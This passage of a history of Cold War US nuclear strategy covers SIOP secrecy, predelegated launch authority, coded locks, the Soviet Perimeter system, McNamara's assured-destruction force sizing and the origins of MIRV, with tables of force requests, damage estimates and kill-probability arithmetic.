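Military resistance explains only part of the delay, because several civilian officials also doubted that anyone could keep a nuclear war limited. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, warned that the Soviets might escalate through a misunderstanding, and Kissinger's own planning staff at the State Department feared that leaders with small options would become overconfident. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Too Mild a Nuclear Option*, Kissinger himself complained in 1974 that many of the limited options were too timid and might encourage an enemy to keep fighting. Planners needed an attack small enough for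 the Soviets to recognize as limited but large enough to make them stop.

In the late 1970s, Jimmy Carter's administration wrote new guidance that gave less weight to destroying the Soviet economy's ability to recover. In July 1980, Carter signed a directive calling for more flexible plans. Limited options became available only in the late 1970s and early 1980s, about twenty years after McNamara's staff first asked for them.

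### Secrecy, complexity and interpretation

Planners classified the plan as "Extremely Sensitive Information", a category that kept it even from people with top secret clearances. Burr thinks it possible that no civilian official ever saw the full document, which consisted largely of timing sheets for individual bombers and missiles. When Kissinger visited SAC headquarters in March 1970, the commander, General Bruce Holloway, told the Pentagon that his officers had deliberately not gone into "certain aspects" of the plan.

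Secrecy also limited review inside the military. In the summer of 1961 the Navy ran its own simulation of SIOP-62. Power disputed the simulation's assumptions and complained that civilian contractors who took part might have compromised the plan. The Navy was confident that they had not. Power nevertheless stopped his own staff's hand-played war games of the plan, had the material destroyed, and asked the Joint Chiefs to stop other commands' games involving SAC's forces. The Joint Chiefs refused but barred civilian contractors from war games of current plans.

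The president also lost a source of outside estimates. Late in 1964 the Net Evaluation Subcommittee briefed senior officials on a possible war in Europe, and its work implied McNamara's plans for defending Germany would cost more than he had said. James Goodby, who worked on the report, recalled that McNamara became visibly angry. The next day McNamara proposed abolishing the subcommittee, arguing that it duplicated work that Pentagon offices did better, and President Johnson agreed.

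The plan's complexity protected it from review as much as its secrecy did. Preparing SIOP-63 took 186 people, with help from SAC's own staff, about eight months of long working days. They had to route every aircraft and missile, then check that no weapon would destroy another on the way. The Joint Chiefs approved the plan without changes after two days of briefings. McNamara heard part of the presentation and later praised Power's staff. A secretary of defense who wanted a different plan had to send the staff new guidance and wait for the next version.

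The planners spent two months working out what the general statements in the guidance meant. It required them to use the available forces "to maximize the achievement of the objectives" and set no upper limit on damage, so they could comply by finding a target for every weapon. It did limit fallout over friendly, neutral and satellite countries, but in some scenarios the fallout exceeded the Joint Chiefs' limits even after the staff had chosen smaller weapons and higher explosions. The Joint Chiefs approved the plan and asked the staff to keep trying to reduce the fallout. Burr suggests that the damage goals may have taken priority.

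Philip Odeen, an aide to Kissinger, wrote in January 1973 that nuclear policy had "for too long" been outside the president's control. Most of the officers involved had followed their instructions. Presidents had approved the aims of the plan in a few sentences, and the staff in Omaha had decided how many weapons were needed to meet them.

### Authority to launch without the president

Eisenhower also decided who could use nuclear weapons if nobody could reach him. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), he asked the State and Defense Departments for a policy in March 1956. Late that year he authorized air defense forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957 and instructions to the heads of SAC and the Atlantic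 and European commands in late 1959.

The instructions treated three situations differently, as the National Security Archive explains from papers released later:

- Commanders could attack incoming bombers, or submarines about to fire on the United States, without consulting the president. The explosions would be high in the air or at sea, so Eisenhower thought this a much less serious matter.
- If Soviet forces attacked major American forces overseas, the commander had to make every effort to reach the president. If he could not, or if he faced a catastrophic defeat, he could use nuclear weapons against the attackers. He could not strike Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack.
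- After a nuclear attack on the United States, the SAC commander could order retaliation against the Soviet Union if he could not reach the president.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* told the SAC commander to make sure that nobody assumed launch authority "through accident or misinformation". Before using it, he had to confirm, through procedures the president had approved, that an attack had occurred. His authority would end as soon as he could communicate with the president or a successor.

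Eisenhower spent more than a year tightening the instructions that authorized commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes his concern that the drafts would give local commanders too much freedom. In 1958 he wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions and to certify that they had shown them to nobody else. But the section on American forces overseas did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks, so if Soviet tanks had overrun the American army in West Germany, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

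In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him that a commander who could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy let the instructions delegating launch authority stand, and they were in force during the crises over Berlin and Cuba. In January 1963 McNamara told other officials that predelegation was "not in the US interest", because a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. Yet in March 1964 McNamara recommended that Johnson approve updated instructions that were "basically the same", and Johnson did.

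That autumn Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate, spoke publicly about predelegation. Johnson denied that any such authority existed. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record. The later instructions are still secret. Studies by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and scholar of nuclear command, indicate that predelegation continued until at least the late 1980s.

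### Coded locks

Engineers at Sandia developed locks called permissive action links, which keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the correct code. A commander without the code cannot arm the weapon, even with advance permission to use it. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered the locks for the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, some of which were on allied aircraft with only a few American guards.

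SAC worried more that a lock might block a legitimate order. Blair, who had served in a Minuteman crew in the early 1970s, wrote in 2004 that SAC had installed the coded locks McNamara wanted on these missiles but set every digit to zero. He recalled that crews had to confirm, as part of their launch checklist, that the panel still showed zeros, and he dated the first real codes to 1977. McNamara told Blair he was shocked and outraged. The Air Force later told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman.

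Blair is a good witness to what his checklist said, but a weaker one to who chose the zeros and why. The missiles had other protections, since two officers had to turn their keys together. But if he was right, SAC had formally obeyed an order while defeating its purpose. That would fail the test of loyalty used here, which Power's open defense of SIOP-62 passes.

### Perimeter

Former Soviet generals told American interviewers that throughout the Cold War they had feared an American first strike in a crisis. In early 1985 the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, a system for ordering retaliation if such a strike killed its leaders or cut their communications. Its main component was a group of command missiles that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As they flew over the country, they would broadcast a launch order to the surviving nuclear forces. In a test the previous November,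 a command missile sent the order and an intercontinental missile launched in response.

The fullest account of how the system worked comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on nuclear command systems and who spoke at length to the American journalist David Hoffman. He said that duty officers in a deep bunker could launch the command missiles if three conditions were met: the leadership had activated the system in a crisis, the officers had lost contact with the leadership, and sensors measuring light, radiation and ground shocks showed nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. People therefore still decided whether to activate the system and whether to launch the command missiles, though by most accounts the broadcast order would have bypassed the crews of the ordinary missiles.

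Perimeter's existence is well documented. The bureau that designed the command missile has described it in published histories, and in 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said the system was still in service. Information about the conditions for activating it and the role of the duty officers comes mainly from interviews. Some former officials described a version that would have launched without any human decision, while others said the leadership had considered and rejected such a version. Yarynich and Hoffman take the second view, which is more plausible because Yarynich had inside knowledge of the command system.

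### The case for delegation

Both arrangements were meant to convince an attacker that killing the leaders would not prevent retaliation. Soviet submarines near the American coast could have hit Washington within minutes, and if nobody could order a launch after the leaders died, thousands of surviving weapons might have gone unused. Yarynich thought Perimeter also made a mistaken launch less likely, because a leader who trusted it could respond to an uncertain warning by activating it and waiting, instead of firing before any missiles arrived.

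Predelegation carried the risk that McNamara described, and Perimeter depended on sensors and on a few officers who would have known little about what was happening above them. Secrecy also weakened the deterrent effect of both, because a threat works best when the other side knows about it. American predelegation became public only in the early 1980s, and Blair first described Perimeter to Western readers in 1993. A careful enemy might have guessed that such arrangements existed, so they probably had some deterrent effect.

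Neither arrangement required a large arsenal. An order that reached two hundred surviving missiles would have served this purpose about as well as one that reached two thousand.

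## McNamara, systems analysis and assured destruction, 1961–1968

Robert McNamara, a former president of the Ford Motor Company, became secretary of defense in January 1961. He wanted smaller attack options, and he wanted to know how many bombers and missiles the country needed, a question Burke had pressed without getting an answer. According to *Promise and Power*, Shapley's (1993) biography of McNamara, he heard the argument in a briefing in his first weeks that 200 Polaris missiles would deter a Soviet attack for good. Burr reports that he reacted well to the briefing, but that Air Force ideas soon influenced him more.

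McNamara also brought young civilian analysts into the Pentagon, many from RAND, and they became known as the Whiz Kids. Charles Hitch and the economist Alain Enthoven led the work they called systems analysis.

### The requests of 1961

That September McNamara sent Kennedy *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* (1961), which compared the services' requests with his own recommendations. For the fiscal 1963 budget, the Air Force and the Navy had each requested far more of its own missiles than anyone else thought necessary.

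| Who recommended | New Minutemen in silos | New Polaris missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 600 | 0 |
| Navy and Marine Corps | at most 100 | 160 |
| Army | at most 100 | 96 |
| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | at most 300 | 96 |
| Joint Chiefs together, September 11 | 300 | 128 |
| McNamara | 100 | 96 |

The differences grew over time. By mid-1967 the Air Force wanted 2,300 Minutemen in silos, 300 on mobile launchers, and 45 more B-52s than McNamara did. The Navy wanted 720 Polaris missiles, enough for the 45 submarines Burke had proposed. McNamara recommended 900 Minutemen in silos, 100 mobile ones, and 656 Polaris missiles on 41 submarines. Including the older Atlas and Titan missiles, the services wanted 3,569 missiles and McNamara 1,887. Over five years, the services' forces would have cost about $10 billion more than his $31 billion program.

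McNamara's own plan was still a large buildup. It raised the number of weapons on alert from 1,390 in 1961 to 4,180 in 1967.

### How the analysts compared forces

Systems analysis began with an objective, which for McNamara in 1961 was to strike back at Soviet bomber bases and missile sites after a Soviet attack while keeping enough weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet cities. A study by General Hickey's staff supplied the targets, between 1,350 and 2,200 aim points for 1967. The analysts then assumed a well-planned Soviet first strike and estimated how many American weapons would survive, work and get through the defenses. They did this three times, with optimistic, median and pessimistic figures.

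Next they compared different ways of reaching the objective at equal cost, counting the price of each weapon and the cost of operating it for five years. A wing of B-52s with its tankers and air-launched missiles cost as much as 250 Minutemen or six Polaris submarines. One Titan cost about as much as four Minutemen. Bombers also had to take off early in a war to survive, whereas missiles in silos or submarines could wait for orders. McNamara rejected more B-52s and Titans for these reasons.

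Finally the analysts looked for the point at which more money bought little additional destruction. McNamara's memorandum gives the expected results for 1967, as the percentage of each kind of target destroyed:

| Target | McNamara's force, median case | Services' force, median case | McNamara's force, pessimistic case | Services' force, pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban industrial floor space | 79 | 79 | 68 | 68 |
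| Bomber bases | 94 | 99 | 81 | 99 |
| Unprotected ICBM sites | 82 | 97 | 43 | 97 |
| Hardened ICBM sites | 7 | 25 | 1 | 5 |

McNamara concluded that the extra $10 billion yielded "very little in terms of target destruction". This was true for cities, against which the two forces did equally well, but less true for military targets. In the pessimistic case, the services' force destroyed more than twice as many of the unprotected missile sites. McNamara considered that case improbable, and neither force could do much against the hardened silos he thought the Soviets would logically build next. But an Air Force officer who wanted to prepare for the pessimistic case could have used the same table to argue for the larger force.

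White House advisers drew a different conclusion from it. *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* (1961) praised McNamara's analysis as a revolution in military budgeting, but reported that most of the reviewers thought the forces he proposed exceeded what military reasons alone could justify. They asked whether the 29 Polaris submarines already on order, which threatened about 150 cities, would not be enough.

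### The assured destruction standard

In 1961 McNamara rejected what he called "minimum deterrence" because it would leave Soviet forces untouched if war came and weaken the protection of allies. But the counterforce strategy he chose instead did not limit the services' requests for long. Shapley writes that the Air Force cited it in the fiscal 1964 budget to ask for more Minutemen and a new bomber, just as McNamara was realizing that the buildup had to stop.

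McNamara's target list had 200 aim points in cities for both 1965 and 1967, while the estimate for hardened missile sites rose from 200–500 to 400–1,100. Leitenberg (2026) writes that a list of cities is "more or less a constant".

In September 1963 McNamara asked General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, for a study that divided American forces into blocks. The first block had to be able to destroy the Soviet Union "as a viable society", which he defined as killing 30 percent of its people and destroying 50 percent of its industry. A second block would limit damage to the United States by attacking Soviet weapons. A third would provide a full first strike, if anyone could show that this was attainable and worth the cost. The requirement for the first block became the standard of assured destruction, which American forces had to meet after absorbing a Soviet attack.

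By November 1963 the standard also included 150 cities and the Soviet government's control centers. In *Assured Destruction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011), the arms control specialist Michael Krepon gives the initial standard as 25 to 30 percent of the population and two-thirds of industry, which does not match the 1963 documents and may come from a later statement. By 1968 the standard was 20 to 25 percent of the population and half of industry.

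The measure of industry also changed. *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), McNamara's draft memorandum to President Johnson, explains that earlier calculations had given weight to war industries, which were concentrated enough for a few weapons to destroy. The new calculations used total industrial output, so the same attack destroyed a smaller share. Destroying half of Soviet industry was therefore a stricter test in 1968 than in 1963.

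In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith called these percentages a judgment by the secretary of defense that the president and Congress accepted. Nobody derived them from evidence about what Soviet leaders feared. McNamara wrote to Johnson in 1965 that "we cannot and need not state with precision" how much destruction deterrence required.

### Where the curve flattens

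Enthoven and Smith published the calculation behind the standard. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on their book, McNamara gave Congress the same figures in his annual statements. The table shows what one-megaton warheads would do to the Soviet Union if they reached their targets. The last column, added here, divides the additional deaths by the additional warheads.

| Warheads delivered | Soviet dead (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed | Additional deaths per 100 additional warheads (millions) |
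|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 15% | 59% | 37 |
| 200 | 52 | 21% | 72% | 15 |
| 400 | 74 | 30% | 76% | 11 |
| 800 | 96 | 39% | 77% | 5.5 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 44% | 77% | 3.3 |
| 1,600 | 116 | 47% | 77% | 1.8 |

The first 100 warheads in the table destroy 59 percent of Soviet industry, the next 100 add 13 percentage points, and the 1,400 after that add only five. Deaths level off more slowly because the Soviet population was spread over many more places than the factories were. Still, the last 400 warheads kill about a fifth as many people as the first 100.

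Fewer than 100 warheads would have met the 1968 standard for industry. Killing 21 percent of the population would have taken 200 warheads, and killing 25 percent would have taken just under 300. In 1965 McNamara's analysts calculated the cost of assured destruction using 400 delivered warheads, a number that left a margin. Going from 400 to 800 would have killed another 22 million people and destroyed one more percentage point of industry.

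In a September 1967 speech, McNamara said that American alert forces carried more than 2,200 weapons, averaging more than a megaton each. If half survived a Soviet attack, the remaining 1,100 or so would be nearly three times the 400 he thought sufficient, though some of the 1,100 would fail or be shot down.

The table shows when another hundred warheads would add little destruction, but not how much destruction was enough to deter. A Soviet leader might have found the 37 million deaths from the first hundred unacceptable. The analysts had a good argument against buying more warheads, but a much weaker one that the country needed as many as it had.

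### One thousand Minutemen

McNamara's Minuteman goal went up and down for several years. In 1961 he planned 1,100 missiles in silos by 1969, plus 100 mobile ones, which the administration soon dropped. A later projection was 1,300, but in 1963 he proposed 1,200. The Air Force wanted more.

Kermit Gordon, the budget director, examined the 1963 proposal in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*. McNamara's figures showed that, if weapons performed as expected, American forces in 1969 could meet the standard without any Minutemen. Bombers and submarines alone would kill half the Soviet population and destroy 57 percent of Soviet industry. In the pessimistic case, 950 Minutemen almost met the standard, with 29 percent of the population killed and 50 percent of industry destroyed.

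Gordon nevertheless asked only for delays that would save $571 million in the fiscal 1965 budget, and he kept 1,200 as the planning goal. He expected opponents to point out that the other chiefs had agreed to McNamara's number, which was already well below the Air Force's. He also expected them to doubt that Congress and the public would accept a military budget with no further growth in strategic forces.

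An unsigned White House comment of 1963, which the State Department later published, was more skeptical. Carl Kaysen, Kennedy's deputy national security adviser, probably wrote it, since Smith attributes similar views to him in *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22*. According to the comment, the pessimistic case required six separate things to go badly at once. Even if each had a 50 percent chance, the chance of all six was one in 64. The last 250 Minutemen, which would cost about a billion dollars over five years, were insurance against that case.

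The comment also compared three years of McNamara's memoranda. He had justified the force by counterforce in 1961, by limiting damage in 1962 and by assured destruction in 1963, yet the planned number of ballistic missiles was 1,987, then 2,163, then 1,972. One explanation was that McNamara thought these were the lowest numbers the services would accept. The author did not pursue the matter, partly because he did not want to give "Goldwaterism" a target before an election. He suspected that Enthoven would respond with a new argument for the same numbers.

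McNamara probably chose the standard with the planned force in mind. According to a draft of August 1963, 1,200 Minutemen, the number he was then proposing, would bring the pessimistic result to 30 percent of the population and 51 percent of industry. The next month he gave Taylor a standard of 30 and 50 percent. By November revised calculations gave the same result for 1,000 missiles. The close match suggests that the analysts knew what the planned force could destroy before McNamara set the standard.

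The goal then fell to 1,000. Burr dates McNamara's recommendation of that number to December 1963, but Gordon was still discussing 1,200 that month. By November 1965 McNamara described 1,000 as the level already approved. McGeorge Bundy later wrote, in a passage Krepon quotes, that McNamara chose "a number that Congress would find acceptably large" and could not have proved it necessary. According to Bundy, the Air Force wanted between 2,400 and 10,000.

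McNamara's calculations gave him a strong case against 2,300 missiles, and the rest of the White House accepted it. They gave him an equally good case against most of the 1,000, but he did not press it, so that figure owed more to bargaining than to analysis. He also made smaller concessions. When the chiefs complained in September 1961 about the retirement of the old B-47 bombers, he added five wings of them to his plan for the next two years.

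### The end of the B-70

The Air Force had designed the B-70 to cross Soviet territory at three times the speed of sound and about 70,000 feet. By 1960 Soviet missiles could reach aircraft at that height, as the loss of an American U-2 had shown. Eisenhower had already cut the program to a prototype, and in March 1961 Kennedy limited it to development.

In his memorandum that September, McNamara explained why the design no longer made sense. Studies of air defense had found that flying low, or attacking the defenses, worked better than trying "to out-run the defenses at high altitude". Missiles would also reach Soviet airfields sooner than any bomber could. The Air Force then renamed the aircraft the RS-70, for reconnaissance and strike, and proposed that it search for targets that missiles had missed. This counterforce mission depended on McNamara's own strategy.

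The bomber had strong support in Congress. In early 1962 the House Armed Services Committee, under Carl Vinson, drafted a bill that "directed" the administration to spend $491 million on it. Kennedy took Vinson for a walk in the White House garden, and Vinson agreed to change the word to "authorized". Two prototypes eventually flew, but the aircraft never went into production.

In 1961 McNamara had offered the bomber force Skybolt, an air-launched missile meant to help the B-52s get through Soviet defenses. Its estimated cost kept rising. In December *GAM-87A Skybolt Revised Program* (1961), a memorandum to the secretary of the Air Force, warned that there were limits to what the Pentagon should pay. The administration canceled Skybolt the following year.

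The Air Force kept pressing for a new bomber. LeMay, by then its chief of staff, raised the idea with Johnson in December 1963, and in January he sent the other chiefs his reasons, which appear in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1964-1968, Volume X, National Security Policy*. In 1965 McNamara calculated that bombers would be cheaper insurance than additional missiles only if American missiles performed less than about half as well as he expected against existing Soviet defenses, or about 30 percent as well against better ones. He refused full development of the new aircraft, 200 of which would have cost $8.9 billion, and instead approved 210 bomber versions of the smaller F-111. The Air Force kept studying the larger aircraft, which later became the B-1, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

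### What the standard left out

Assured destruction limited how many missiles and bombers the country bought but not how many warheads they carried, and McNamara soon approved missiles that carried several. His *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* on the fiscal 1968 budget kept the Minutemen at 1,000 but planned multiple warheads for 400 of them and for the missiles on 31 submarines. The standard also did not apply to the short-range weapons that made up most of the stockpile.

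The standard also had no effect on targeting. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that McNamara never changed SIOP-63, whose planners aimed only 18 percent of the weapons at cities and industry. The staff in Omaha still found a target for every weapon. McNamara's memoranda used assured destruction to decide what to buy, and the analysts could argue that this was its only purpose. But using one standard to buy weapons and another to aim them left open the question of how many targets were enough.

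A fixed standard also let the services argue for a larger force by forecasting a worse threat. In 1965 McNamara tested his forces against a threat he did not consider likely, in which the Soviets combined missiles carrying several accurate warheads each with a good missile defense. As a precaution, he continued development of the Poseidon submarine missile, at a cost of about $1.1 billion, and a year later he recommended deploying it.

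Critics in the Air Force complained that the standard did nothing to protect Americans if deterrence failed. Harold Brown, who had moved from Livermore to become the Pentagon's research director, had assigned the general study of damage limitation to Kent, by then a brigadier general. McNamara answered the critics with calculations. His 1965 memorandum estimated that a Soviet first strike in 1975 would kill 130 to 135 million Americans. Missile defenses and other measures costing $28 billion might reduce the toll to between 80 and 95 million. But if the Soviets responded by adding missiles, the toll would rise to between 105 and 110 million, and the missiles would cost much less than the defenses. This was a strong argument if the Soviet Union did respond that way, but nobody could be sure it would.

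McNamara's answer about allies was less complete. He told Johnson that the ability to destroy Soviet cities would also deter a nuclear attack on allies. That did not cover an invasion by Soviet tanks, the case he had raised himself in 1961, for which he relied on conventional forces. The 1961 plans had spending on general purpose forces rising from $17.2 billion to $20 billion over five years, while spending on strategic weapons fell by more than half.

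Intelligence was a further weakness, as the Air Force forecast too many Soviet missiles and the CIA later forecast too few. In 1961 the Air Force made the highest estimate, predicting that the Soviet Union would have about 850 ICBMs by mid-1964, but the Soviets had only 224 in mid-1965. The CIA then forecast 400 to 700 for 1970, over Air Force objections, and the actual number was 1,440. McNamara had told Kennedy that the United States would not let itself be seriously outnumbered and could expand Minuteman production within about 26 months. When the Soviets did pull ahead, American leaders built no more silos, which they did not need if the aim was to be able to destroy Soviet cities.

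### Information and authority

McNamara succeeded where Burke had failed partly because he had his own calculations. The services still supplied much of the data on their weapons, but they no longer had the only staff that could turn it into a requirement. Few outsiders, however, could check the work of McNamara's analysts. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk praised the "conceptual clarity" of the budget memoranda but commented on only two of them, partly because the material was so long and complex. American Heritage blames the hostility toward the analysts partly on their youth and occasional lack of tact.

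McNamara also had authority that a rival service chief lacked. He decided which requests reached the president, and both Kennedy and Johnson supported him. Officers he overruled objected openly, then carried out his decisions. LeMay wrote a critique of McNamara's force levels in September 1961, but the Air Force built the 1,000 Minutemen it was allowed.

The services kept asking for larger forces despite the cap. In 1961 their proposals cost about $10 billion more than McNamara's over five years. In 1965, when they also wanted a large missile defense, a new interceptor and a new bomber, the gap was $23 billion. But the limit on launchers lasted after McNamara left office in February 1968. The ICBM force was then fixed at 1,054, including 54 Titans, and the country still had 1,047 ICBM silos in 1983. He had much less control over the war plan, which civilians did not review thoroughly until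 the Cold War was over.

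## Multiple warheads and missile accuracy, 1962–1983

By the late 1970s the 1,054 ICBMs and 656 submarine missiles that McNamara had settled on could attack more than four times as many targets as in 1967, because most of them now carried several separately aimed warheads.

### How a MIRVed missile works

MIRV stands for multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle. On a missile with MIRVs, the large rocket stages burn for the first few minutes of flight and then drop away, leaving a small maneuvering stage called the bus. The bus carries the warheads, a guidance system and an engine that can stop and restart. Gyroscopes track its direction, accelerometers measure changes in its speed, and a computer calculates where a warhead would land if the bus released it at that moment.

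The bus adjusts its course until the calculated landing point matches the first target, releases a warhead and backs away gently. It then changes its speed and direction slightly to line up the next target. After release, the warheads coast unguided through space and fall through the atmosphere inside protective cones. The bus has little fuel, so the targets have to lie within an area called the footprint.

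At intercontinental range, an error of one foot per second in a warhead's speed at release moves its landing point by roughly a mile. The bus's small engine can correct such small errors much better than a large rocket stage can, so the bus made missiles more accurate as well as allowing each warhead to be aimed separately.

An earlier system, the multiple reentry vehicle (MRV), only scattered its warheads around a single target. The Navy chose it in 1959 for a version of Polaris that carried three warheads.

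### Where the parts came from

*MIRV* (Buchonnet 1976), a classified history written at Livermore, traces the idea of multiple warheads to the mid-1950s, when engineers expected the Soviet Union to build missile defenses. Several warheads arriving together could overwhelm the defenders' radars or use up their interceptors. A Pentagon committee recommended the method in 1958, along with decoys.

Aiming each warhead separately required technology from several other programs. The competing weapons laboratories supplied small thermonuclear warheads. Satellite engineers developed the Able-Star and Transtage upper stages, which could release several satellites from one rocket. Gyroscopes and onboard computers improved at the same time. In late 1962 and early 1963, several groups independently combined these elements into the MIRV concept. Ted Greenwood, a political scientist whose *Making the MIRV*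 (1975) is a standard study of the decision, also found that the concept had no single inventor.

In August 1962 planners intended to put one of the Air Force's new Mark 12 warheads on each Minuteman missile. By June 1964 they wanted a cluster of them aimed at a single target, and in the budget review that autumn the Pentagon chose to have each warhead aimed independently, an arrangement known as MIRV. Minuteman II was too small to carry three of the warheads to full range. One of the missile's engine contractors had been trying for years to sell the Air Force a wider third stage, and in March 1966 the Pentagon approved it for a new model, Minuteman III. In early flight tests, some warheads spun so fast that they broke apart in the atmosphere. The first Minuteman IIIs became operational in June 1970, and Poseidon, the Navy's MIRVed submarine missile, followed in 1971.

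### Different reasons for the same weapon

John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told the Senate in 1968 that MIRV had begun with target planning. In 1961 and 1962 planners had found more aim points than there would be Minuteman missiles, and dividing each missile's payload let them cover those points with fewer missiles. By this account, the growing target lists that had earlier justified more bombs also led to MIRV.

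The Air Force's leaders did not welcome this solution at first. Buchonnet reports that LeMay and his successor as chief of staff, John McConnell, preferred large warheads. They had a sound military reason, because a small warhead must land close to its target, and in 1963–64 intelligence officers had precise positions for only about a tenth of the 70 Soviet ICBM launch pads they knew of. Air Staff officers also feared that MIRV would weaken their case for a larger Minuteman force. The Air Force's missile development organization, however, favored multiple warheads.

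McNamara liked MIRV because it let him refuse the extra Minutemen and still cover more targets, and the Air Staff feared it for the same reason. It also helped him argue against an American missile defense, because the Soviets could defeat one cheaply with multiple warheads of their own. Leitenberg's *The Origin of MIRV* notes that senior civilians such as Harold Brown had to persuade the Joint Chiefs of the advantages of multiple warheads.

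The Navy's missile office had been designing a successor to Polaris that could get through the defenses of Soviet cities. In November 1964 the Pentagon instructed it to add independent aiming of the warheads and better guidance, and to make the ability to destroy hardened military targets a goal. Harvey Sapolsky, a historian of the Polaris program whom Leitenberg quotes, believed that only a few people in the program fully realized its mission might be changing.

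Officials later disagreed about how much Soviet missile defenses had mattered. Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defense, testified in 1969 that MIRV was unrelated to the defense system the Soviets were building around Moscow, because MIRV's funding had begun earlier. But Buchonnet shows that American planners worried about future Soviet defenses well before anyone proposed MIRV. Laird also wanted to keep MIRV even if the two countries agreed to limit defenses, so he had a motive to say the programs were unrelated. Krepon reports in *Why MIRV?* that Foster, also in 1969, called MIRV "our hedge" in case the Soviets were trying to protect their cities. Buchonnet thinks either the defenses or the number of targets would probably have been reason enough for MIRV.

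Greenwood argues that MIRV succeeded because organizations with conflicting aims could all support it. McNamara got his limit on missiles, the planners got their warheads, and the Air Force and the Navy each got a new missile. All of them acted within their authority, and McNamara was trying to restrain the buildup.

### The arithmetic of accuracy

Engineers measure accuracy by circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half of the warheads aimed at a point will land. A hardened target, such as a missile silo, survives unless a warhead explodes within a certain distance, the lethal radius (LR). If misses scatter evenly in all directions around the target, the chance that one warhead destroys it is:

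P = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

When LR equals CEP, the exponent is 1 and the chance is 50 percent, as the definition of CEP requires. The ratio is squared because the warhead can miss in two dimensions. For an illustrative lethal radius of 0.2 nautical miles, the formula gives these results:

| CEP (nautical miles) | Chance with one warhead | Chance with two warheads | Yield that would give the same result at a CEP of 0.2 |
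|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16% | 29% | one-eighth |
| 0.2 | 50% | 75% | the same |
| 0.1 | 94% | 99.6% | eight times |

The lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield, so doubling it takes eight times the yield. Halving the CEP improves the chance of destroying a target just as much and adds no weight. In a 1964 letter published by Burr, Jack Ruina, an MIT professor who advised the Pentagon, wrote that better accuracy would reduce the yield needed for counterforce "very dramatically".

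In 1967 Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, compared a single ten-megaton warhead with ten warheads of 50 kilotons, Poseidon's typical load. The ten small warheads had one-twentieth of the yield but would destroy ten times as many airfields and other unprotected targets, though only 1.2 to 1.7 times as many silos. If the large warhead was certain to destroy one silo, each small one had a 12 to 17 percent chance. By the formula, halving the CEP would raise that chance to between 40 and 53 percent, enough for the ten warheads to destroy four or five silos.

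Hardening silos offset gains in accuracy. Soviet engineers built their silos of the early 1970s to withstand about 300 pounds of pressure per square inch, and by one estimate they later raised this to 2,500. That would roughly halve a warhead's lethal radius and cancel the benefit of halving the CEP. Engineers on each side therefore always had a reason to ask for another improvement.

### The exchange ratio

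The exchange ratio is the number of enemy missiles an attacker destroys for each missile it fires. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos with one warhead apiece, and each warhead has a 50 percent chance of destroying a silo. An attacker that fires all its missiles destroys about 500 and has none left, while the victim still has about 500, so attacking leaves the attacker worse off.

If every missile carries ten such warheads, the attacker can put two on every silo with only 200 missiles. These destroy about 750 of the victim's missiles, an exchange ratio of almost four to one, and leave the attacker with 800 missiles and the victim with 250. At a CEP of 0.1, the attacker would need only one warhead per silo, so 100 missiles would destroy about 940, a ratio of more than nine to one. Both sides can make this calculation, so each has an incentive to strike first and reason to fear that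 the other will.

*Coping with MIRV in a MAD World* (Potter, 1977) reports that scientists at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon, warned of this problem as early as 1962. Potter considered their argument persuasive for that time, when both countries had few submarine missiles, but less so by 1969. By then submarines carried nearly 30 percent of American long-range launchers, and an enemy could not find them. Putting MIRVs on submarines increased the number of warheads that would survive a first strike. Secretary of Defense Schlesinger said in 1974 that even after a brilliantly executed Soviet attack, the United States could destroy more than 75 percent of Soviet industry.

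The Soviet position was weaker because about three-quarters of Soviet long-range launchers in 1969 were ICBMs and less than 15 percent were on submarines. American MIRVs therefore threatened most of the force, and Soviet planners could reasonably treat them as preparation for a first strike. The National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)* points out that Buchonnet's own list of MIRV's advantages includes the "enhancement of a first-strike capability".

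### Momentum, demand and invention

Herbert York had worked at Livermore and the Pentagon and knew many of the people who developed MIRV's components. In *The Origins of MIRV* (1973), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, he concluded that no administrative decision could have stopped MIRV, because several programs were producing the same technology for different reasons and engineers would have found a way around a barrier in any one of them. He did not claim that this was true of every weapon. The institute's summary treats MIRV as a special case and says that sufficiently strong and willing political leaders could usually prevent a major weapon.

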